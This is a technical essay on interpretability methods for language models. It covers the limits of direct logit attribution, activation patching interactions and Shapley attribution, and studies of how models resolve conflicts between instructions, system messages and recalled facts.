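| | Final state | σ | Logit difference | Effect of the removed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | (2, 1) | 1.58 | +0.63 | |
| A removed | (−1, 1) | 1.00 | −2.00 | +2.63 |
| B removed | (3, 0) | 2.12 | +1.41 | −0.78 |

The effects of +2.63 and −0.78 sum to +1.85, almost three times the actual logit difference. Without A, B lowers the difference by 2 instead of 1.26. DLA's terms sum to the actual difference because they all use the σ of the full run, which neither reduced network would have.

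The two methods agree on the signs here, but they can disagree. Suppose a third component C writes (4, 3). Its product with u is +1, the final state becomes (6, 4), and σ rises to 5.10. DLA gives C a contribution of +0.20 in favor of X. But the logit difference is now +0.39, and removing C would raise it to +0.63, so C's effect measured by removal is −0.24. The signs differ because C adds a little to X's lead directly but, by raising σ, shrinks the lead that A and B had produced by more.

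### How large the error is in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head of GPT-2 small. They subtracted a head's output from the final state, recomputed the normalization, and recorded the change in the correct next token's logit. This is a direct effect because later components don't respond, but it lets the scale change, unlike the direct effect defined at the start. Across 1,000 text sequences, DLA differed from this measured effect by 49% of the average effect size, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

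An average error of half the effect is large, though it doesn't measure how often DLA gets the sign wrong. Baroni and colleagues also measured a single logit rather than a difference between logits. A change in σ scales any offset shared by all the logits, which would cancel in a difference, so the error for logit differences may not be the same.

They then compared GPT-2 small with a version that has no such normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had found that replacing every scale with a constant at once damages the model irreparably, but that replacing them step by step, with further training in between, lets it recover. Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the resulting GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control that received the same extra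 training but kept its normalization.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Average DLA error |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Extra training, normalization kept | 58% |
| Extra training, normalization removed | 0% |

With a constant normalization divisor, direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect are the same formula, so the difference between them must be 0%. The control is more informative because it rules out the extra training as the reason for the improvement.

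Heimersheim took the model's recovery as evidence that treating the scale as a constant probably doesn't hide important behavior. That inference is open to doubt, because a model may learn to do without something the original used. The added training might replace the lost function or leave the model slightly worse.

Removing normalization did not make attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation to activation patching, more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the indirect object identification (IOI) task, patching the residual stream before each layer, where the approximation is known to be poor. The remaining non-linear steps, in the attention weights and the MLP layers, probably explain the lack of improvement. Removing normalization therefore allows an exact split of the final state, but the effects of earlier changes still do not add up.

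### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons seem to affect the output almost entirely through σ. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains how they work, starting from a few neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons should be doing something useful. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had named them entropy neurons, after finding that raising the activation of one of them increased σ and spread the model's probability over more tokens but hardly changed the tokens' order.

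The small example can show the effect. Suppose C writes (3, 3), whose product with u is zero.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.58 | 4.53 |
| A's contribution | +1.90 | +0.66 |
| B's contribution | −1.26 | −0.44 |
| C's contribution | | 0 |
| Logit difference | +0.63 | +0.22 |
| Probability of X | 65% | 55% |

C lowers the model's confidence in X, yet its DLA is exactly zero. C reduces the contributions of A and B by the same factor, so it shrinks X's lead and would shrink Y's lead in the same way if Y were ahead.

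Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found the directions that make this possible in GPT-2 small. About a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively there. To test whether these neurons act through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale greatly reduced the effect on the model's loss for the six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

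They also found such neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When a text repeats itself, these neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. This slightly worsens the prediction when the model is right and improves it when the model is wrong. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small has a similar effect, but it works by lowering the logits of particular tokens. An analyst who used only DLA would see the head's effect and miss that of the neurons.

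Results from models without normalization count against the suggestion that freezing the scale hides nothing important. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium, in the control and in the version without normalization. Replacing the neurons' activations with their average changed the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalization. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 (lower means more confident), and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues think the neurons' lost effect explains only part of this change.

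### Deriving the interaction term

Other non-linear steps also make one component's effect depend on the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects activation patching.

Take a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Let Y(r, m) be the logit difference when the rest of the network runs on prompt r and the component's output comes from prompt m, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. There are four possible runs:

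- Y(1, 1) is the ordinary clean run.
- Y(0, 0) is the ordinary corrupted run.
- Y(0, 1) is denoising, which puts the component's clean output into the corrupted run.
- Y(1, 0) is noising, which puts its corrupted output into the clean run.

From these, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define three quantities:

- the pure indirect effect, Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0);
- the pure direct effect, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0);
- the interaction, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

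The names come from causal mediation analysis, where the cause is the change of prompt. "Indirect" therefore means through the component and "direct" means around it, which differs from the usage in DLA. Adding the three quantities, everything cancels except Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), so

total effect of the prompt = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect. Noising measures Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, so the two procedures give the same result only when the interaction is zero.

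Logic gates illustrate the difference. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both the component and the rest of the network have clean values, while an OR gate outputs 1 if either does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, which sums its inputs.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clean, Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the component clean, Y(0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
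| Only the rest clean, Y(1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both clean, Y(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, the whole effect is interaction, because neither the component nor the rest does anything alone. In the OR gate, either would produce the output alone, so adding their separate effects counts it twice, and the interaction of −1 corrects for this. Noising tests whether the component is necessary while everything else works, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, noising therefore finds all the inputs of an AND gate and denoising finds all those of an OR gate, so a complete search needs both.

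The normalized example also contains an interaction. If a corrupted component writes nothing, A alone gives +1.41, B alone gives −2, and both together give +0.63, so the interaction is 0.63 − 1.41 + 2 = +1.22. A's effect is +1.41 under denoising and +2.63 under noising, although A writes the same vector in both cases.

### Noising and denoising in trained models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head on several tasks and compared the two rankings. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names and therefore had no repeated name to detect. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium, so a researcher who patched in the other direction could get an almost unrelated list of important heads.

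The sizes and even the signs can change too. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.82 | +0.38 | −0.44 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |
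| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |

Head 9.6's clean output raises the right name's lead when the rest of the model is processing other names, but replacing that output in the clean run also raises the lead. The head therefore supports the right name by the first measure and works against it by the second, and both results are correct.

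Copy suppression could plausibly explain the large negative interactions of heads 9.9 and 9.6, though Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't test this. In the clean run, head 10.7 can attend to the right name and offset part of what a name mover adds. It can't do so in the corrupted run, because the right name doesn't appear in the text.

Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern. They contribute almost nothing when the rest of the model runs on a prompt without a repeated name, because other heads need the repetition to use their output. Ranking heads by denoising leaves out eight of the nine early heads that detect repetition. Ranking by noising includes all nine but places the name movers too low.

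These figures are averages, and results for individual prompts vary widely. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the effect's average size.

### Interactions among several components

When a researcher ablates several components together, there is a further term for each group of them. For two components,

effect of ablating both = effect of ablating A + effect of ablating B + cross-interaction.

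The cross-interaction is also the amount by which either component's effect changes when the other is removed. In the unnormalized example, when B responds to A, removing A changes B's effect from −2 to 0. That change of 2 is the cross-interaction, and it is why the total effects add up to −1 instead of +1.

Head 10.7 behaves similarly. Its noising effect is −1.25 in the intact model, +0.27 when the name movers are ablated, and −0.62 when head 8.6 is ablated instead. How strongly head 10.7 works against the right name therefore depends on which other heads are intact.

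Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use interaction to explain why patching underrates backup heads. Four of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified act much like name movers. All four have negative interactions, a pattern that resembles an OR gate, so they rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

The results for pairs only partly support that account. If the four heads were standing in for the name movers, their effects should have grown when the name movers were ablated, but for three of them the effect stayed about the same. Other backup heads did respond, and the effect of head 10.2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31. A negative interaction shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model is working, but not which other heads cause this.

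The clearest failure of addition involves the whole circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated three sets of heads in GPT-2 small:

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. Instead, it lowers the difference less than ablating the circuit alone does, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads favor the right name by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but the wrong name by about 1.08 when it is ablated, so no single number could describe their effect in both cases.

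### Dividing interactions by the Shapley value

An analyst who still wants one number per component needs a rule for dividing the interactions among the components. Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953, in game theory, for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. The analyst starts with every component at its baseline, switches the components on one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. A component's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

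In an AND gate, the first input switched on adds 0 to the output and the second adds 1. In an OR gate, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each input ½ in both gates. The shares always add up to the output, but they don't show whether both inputs are required or either one is enough.

For two components, the rule gives each one its effect alone plus half the interaction. In the normalized example, A gets 1.41 + 0.61 = 2.02 and B gets −2 + 0.61 = −1.39.

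| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | +1.90 | −1.26 | +0.63 |
| A joins first | +1.41 | −0.78 | +0.63 |
| B joins first | +2.63 | −2.00 | +0.63 |
| Shapley value | +2.02 | −1.39 | +0.63 |

The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Gevaert and Saeys set them out as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Dummy: a component that always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount.
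- Anonymity: the labels of the components make no difference.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares in those two.

The proof starts with an output that is 1 when every member of some group of components is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives components outside the group a share of 0. Anonymity gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes these add up to 1. Any other pattern of outputs is a weighted sum of such cases, so linearity determines its shares too.

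These axioms are reasonable for dividing money among partners, but nothing in a transformer's weights enforces them. Anonymity is particularly doubtful. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, so someone could argue that an earlier component should always join first. That would give A +1.41 and B −0.78, which is also an exact split.

Efficiency also has a drawback: the shares can depend on how the analyst groups the components. Suppose an output requires three components at once. The Shapley value gives each of them ⅓. If the analyst counts two of them as a single unit, that unit and the remaining component get ½ each, so the pair's share falls from ⅔ to ½. The Banzhaf value, which averages over all sets of other components instead of all orders, gives each of the three ¼ and the merged pair ½. Merging therefore leaves the pair's share unchanged, but the original three shares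 add up to only ¾. No rule that meets the other requirements can both make the shares add up to the total and keep a pair's combined share the same after merging.

Critics have made similar objections to using the Shapley value for a model's input features. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why anyone should expect importance to be additive when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that, except in narrow settings, the game-theoretic problem doesn't match what people want from an explanation. Gevaert and Saeys, who are more sympathetic, still leave three choices to the user: which behavior to explain, how to remove features and how to weight the results. The same choices arise for components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads also form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, so in practice researchers would have to estimate the Shapley averages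 from a sample of those sets.

The four runs of an AND or OR gate measure the network's outputs, but they don't determine how to divide the interaction, so halving it is a choice. Reporting the interaction as a separate number avoids that choice.

### When an additive split is nearly right

Interactions are sometimes small enough to ignore. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals

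δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that goes around the component, and H measures how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If the later layers are affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, then H is zero and the effects add exactly. If the layers do curve, the interaction is still small when the two changes are small, because it depends on their product.

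We can check this in the normalized example by reducing what A and B write by a tenth instead of removing it.

| Change to A and B | A's effect by denoising | A's effect by noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | +1.41 | +2.63 | +1.22 |
| Reduced by a tenth | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |

For the smaller change, noising and denoising give nearly the same result, but this near-additivity doesn't make DLA's figures right. DLA would predict that the tenth of A's output is worth 0.19 because it leaves out the accompanying change in σ, and that error doesn't disappear as the change gets smaller.

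Measurements in trained models follow this pattern. The rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task whose two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the output of each of six heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit further from its clean value, the heads' interactions grew roughly in proportion.

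It is harder to assume that later layers are affine. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* that transformers cannot represent additive functions of their input features, though this result concerns inputs, not components. Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformer weights, produces networks that are much closer to additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these networks, so a method can pass these tests and still fail on a trained language model.

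Choosing very similar prompts makes the effects easier to add, but it also limits what an experiment can find. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name. The circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, then all rank outside the top 26 by noising. Replacing all the names returns them to the top 26, with head 5.5 ranked second, but their contributions are then almost entirely interaction.

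## What opposed contributions show when instructions and habits conflict

Three studies also split logits on prompts where two sources favor different next words. They found opposed contributions and described them as a competition. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) used prompts that forbid the word a model would otherwise give. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used prompts where a user's instruction contradicts the system message, which is text from the developer that should take priority. Ortu and colleagues used prompts with a false statement that contradicts a fact the model can recall.

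When an instruction conflicts with a habit, a component's negative contribution may be only a signed term in a sum. It may also come with a causal effect, so that changing the component changes which word the model ranks highest. The strongest claim is that the instruction and the habit each have their own process inside the network, and that researchers can change either process without changing the other. A rival interpretation is that one computation turns the whole prompt into one distribution over next words, and that the signs come from how an analyst splits that computation.

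In the small example, deleting the instruction would help distinguish the two readings. If B carries only a habit, its contribution stays at −2.

The three studies made similar choices when they split the logits:

| | Rana | Zeng and colleagues | Ortu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Attention and MLP layers | Each head's output, divided by source text | Layers and single heads |
| Baseline for a component | Zero | Zero | Zero |
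| Tokens compared | The forbidden word alone | The predicted token alone | The false answer minus the true one |
| Paths | Direct | Direct, through attention heads only | Direct |
| Final normalization | Scale fixed at its actual value | Left out | Left out of the formula for components |

Leaving out the scale can't change a term's sign, because the scale divides every term by the same positive number on any one prompt. But the splits count only direct effects and have no term for interactions, so the evidence on whether one side responds to the other has to come from the interventions.

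### A forbidden word

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on 2,500 prompts that each have one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt asked for a single English word, once with an instruction not to use the expected word and once without. The instruction failed more often when the word was more probable without it. Across 40,000 sampled answers, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of cases where that probability was below 20%, and in 44% of cases where it was at least 80%.

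To compare failures with successes, Rana looked at the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. These are the average contributions of the last layer to the forbidden word's logit, for prompts where the word's original probability was at least 80%:

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 |
| Instruction broken (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 |
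| Difference | +0.40 | +2.77 |

At this layer, 87% of the difference between failures and successes comes from the MLP. Without the instruction, the two groups of prompts had nearly identical contributions, so the instruction must have changed the MLP's output. These results don't support a division in which attention carries the instruction and the MLP layers carry the habit.

An MLP layer takes input only from the current position, and both versions of the prompt end with the same token. The instruction can therefore reach the MLP layer only through attention heads, in the same layer or an earlier one, so the MLP layer's change in response to the instruction is an indirect effect of attention. This favors the single-computation reading over one in which the MLP layers supply a fixed habit and attention counteracts it.

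Rana points out that defining failure by whether the word appears builds in part of the gap between the groups. The same applies to the contributions, because they add up to the word's logit, which will tend to be higher on prompts where the model gives the word. The split also covers only that logit, so a positive contribution to "Paris" doesn't mean that the MLP layer raises the logit of "Paris" more than that of the answer the model gives instead.

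Rana's main intervention was activation patching on 250 prompts. The patch replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with its value from the run without the instruction. Patches up to layer 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. On prompts where the model had followed the instruction, patches at layers 18 to 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, a patch at layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and a patch at layer 27 raised it by 0.38. The layer 26 result shows that much of the instruction's effect is already in the stream before the last layer. The layer 27 result doesn't help locate the effect, because replacing the final state simply reproduces the other run's output.

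Where the model had broken the instruction, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely. But Rana sampled equally from five ranges of original probability, while 438 of the 624 failures in the full set come from the highest range. In failures from that range, the instruction reduced the word's probability by 0.19 on average, so the patching result doesn't describe the typical failure.

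Patching one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. Where the heads attended also differed little between failures and successes. When the original probability was high, the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. These figures are averages over heads, so a few specialized heads could still differ more.

All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first version, including one in the patching. The figures show that the instruction has a causal effect visible in the late residual stream, and that attention and MLP layers make contributions of opposite sign. Rana never patched the MLP output alone, so the results don't show whether researchers can change the two contributions separately. Testing this would require replacing the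 late MLP layers' outputs with those from the run without the instruction while holding the attention outputs fixed, and then doing the reverse. If the MLP layers carried only the habit, the first patch would change nothing.

### A system message against a user

Zeng and colleagues build on an earlier study by the same lead researcher, Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*. Both split each attention head's contribution by the text it came from. For a head h and an earlier token t, the direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token is

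c(h, t) = α(h, t) · r·(W_O v(h, t)),

where α is the attention weight from the last position to t, v is the value vector at t, W_O is the head's output matrix and r is the unembedding column of the predicted token. Adding c over the tokens of the system's instruction gives one score, and adding it over the tokens of the user's instruction gives another.

Zeng tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicts such as a system message that asks for at least 10 sentences and a user who asks for fewer than 5. The system instruction's score, summed over all heads, was at least as large as the user instruction's on 6.5% of prompts. In a second set of prompts, the user's message contained both instructions and attributed one to a majority and the other to a minority. The majority instruction's score was at least as large as the minority instruction's on 71% of these prompts.

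The scores match the model's behavior only roughly. On a related set of prompts, Zeng and colleagues found that the same model followed the system's instruction 7% to 11% of the time and the majority's instruction 44% to 60% of the time. The scores rank the two kinds of conflict correctly but overstate how often the model follows the majority. Agreement between overall rates doesn't show that the scores predict which instruction the model follows on a given prompt. The scores also concern only the first token of the answer, which may indicate the language of a reply but gives little indication of how many sentences will follow.

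Zeng interprets opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected a conflict. All the system-user prompts contained a contradiction, and the two instructions' contributions had opposite signs on 25.6% of them. On this interpretation, the model missed the conflict in about three quarters of the prompts. The interpretation also needs a comparison with prompts whose instructions agree, since opposite signs might be just as common there.

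Zeng divides each score by the sum of the two, which hides some of the information in the signs. Scores of +3 for the system and −2 for the user give shares of 3 and −2, but so do scores of −3 and +2. When the signs differ, the shares show which instruction's contribution was larger in magnitude, but not which instruction raised the predicted token.

A higher score for the user's instruction may reflect its position rather than the user's role. In Zeng's system-user prompts, the system's instruction always comes first, so a preference for recent text could produce the same scores as a preference for users. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that an instruction's source determines its position, role and label together. They varied how prompts deliver instructions and tested 14 open-weight models. A policy placed first in the system message lost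 most conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, it won most of the conflicts in which it had an effect.

Zeng and colleagues used the scores to build an intervention called V-Steer. After one pass over the prompt, V-Steer selects the heads in which the user's score exceeds the system's. It multiplies those heads' stored value vectors by 3.5 at the system's instruction and by 0.25 at the user's, and the model then answers using the edited vectors. On the basic system-user conflicts, this raised the share of answers that followed the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama-3.1-70B.

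They also edited other sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads edited | Answers that followed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Those selected by the direct scores | 83.5% |
| Those selected by a gradient method | 83.8% |
| A random half | 58.6% |
| All those the direct scores did not select | 5.4% |
| All | 83.9% |

The fifth row is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter. The gradient method also includes effects through later layers, so its similar result suggests that ignoring these indirect effects does little harm when choosing which heads to edit.

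The edit is less informative about how the unedited network chooses. If we turn up one of two people talking over loudspeakers and turn the other down, listeners will follow the louder one more often, but we don't learn how they choose at equal volume. Editing every head works as well as editing the selected ones, which suggests that much of the gain comes from strengthening one text and weakening the other rather than from intervening where two processes meet. However, editing every head makes degenerate, repetitive answers 14 times as common (0.29% instead of 0.02%).

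With V-Steer, researchers can shift the balance between two pieces of text in either direction. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the edit on prompts with a CEO's instruction and an intern's, the share of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that followed the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. This doesn't establish that the two texts have separate effects. With a version of V-Steer that edits whole messages, strengthening the system's message alone raised the success rate from 6.8% to 42.5%. Strengthening the system's message and weakening the user's to a quarter of its strength raised it to 82.9%.

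Zeng and colleagues tried many settings, but every run in their published sweep strengthened the system's instruction by at least half, so none weakened the user's message alone. With that missing run, one could calculate the interaction between the two edits, as in activation patching. They also leave open whether the selected heads form stable circuits with a causal role in deciding priority.

An experiment in the earlier study gives some reason to doubt that a separate process handles system messages. Zeng took the difference between the average activations on majority-minority prompts and on system-user prompts, and added it to the model's state at layer 12, hoping to strengthen obedience to the system. On a question about the capital of China, answers became shorter whether the request for brevity came from the system or the user. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction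 following regardless of role, but a vector that merely shortened answers would have had the same effect. The test used only one question, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

### A recalled fact against a false statement

Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favored the false answer over the true one 96% of the time.

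Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 33% and 37% of the negative contributions, which favored the true answer. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that particular components have the effects their signs suggest. Both weakening and strengthening the heads of GPT-2 small changed the answers in the expected direction. As a control, Campregher and colleagues later changed randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The model mostly kept giving the false answer unless they multiplied the attention by more than 10.

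The evidence that recalling a fact competes with copying a statement is much weaker. The heads that favor the true answer and those that favor the false one both attend mainly to the false word, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 help the true answer only by suppressing copying. The contributions in GPT-2 small therefore show some heads copying and others suppressing that copying, and the remembered fact gains when copying weakens.

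Even some of the apparent recall was copying. Campregher and colleagues found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer in the subject's name. For example, "Microsoft Office 2007" includes the name of its developer. When they multiplied the two heads' attention by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one, because suppressing the false word made many other words more likely, not only the true one.

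*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports a further problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main result still held on a properly filtered set, where strengthening the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

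But the result depends heavily on the wording and the model. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time with its heads unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the strongest copying head or strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either these roles are spread across more heads in that model, or the attribution missed the important heads.

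Giving each head a single sign can also hide that it favors different answers on different prompts. Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 of Pythia-6.9B favors the false answer when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. Its average contribution over all prompts was close to zero, so an analyst who looked only at averages would have ignored it.

The experiments on GPT-2 small show the signs of two heads' contributions and their causal effects, but they do not show that recall and copying are separate processes. To test this, researchers could disrupt the recall of the fact and check whether the copying heads' contributions stay the same. They could then remove the false statement and check whether the contributions that support the fact stay the same.

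### Whether the two sources use separate parts

Later work on the same kind of conflict makes it less likely that heads divide cleanly into two sets. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) rejects the assumption that some heads serve the model's memory and others the context, and describes the two influences as superposed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarizes the supporting findings that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly and that the effects of several interventions are not always additive. The sign of a head's contribution on one set of prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

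These findings count against fixed roles for heads, but two processes could still exist if they shared components. A more direct test would block the path from one source to the other, and *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) comes close to this. It compares conflicts about entities named in text with conflicts about entities shown in images. Ordinarily, MLP layers at the entity's position promote the remembered fact. When the prompt contradicted that fact for an entity named in text, early attention to the contradicting information weakened the promotion. Blocking the entity's tokens from attending to the context moved the model's preference strongly toward the remembered fact.

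For entities named in text, then, the context largely suppresses recall before it runs in full, rather than overriding it afterwards. Direct logit attribution would miss this suppression, since a contribution that never forms can't appear as a negative term. The suppression supports the single-computation reading for text. For entities shown in images, the context suppressed the MLP layers much less. That is closer to what we would expect from two separate processes, but showing that they are separate would require the reverse intervention, which is to change recall and check whether the use of context stays the same.
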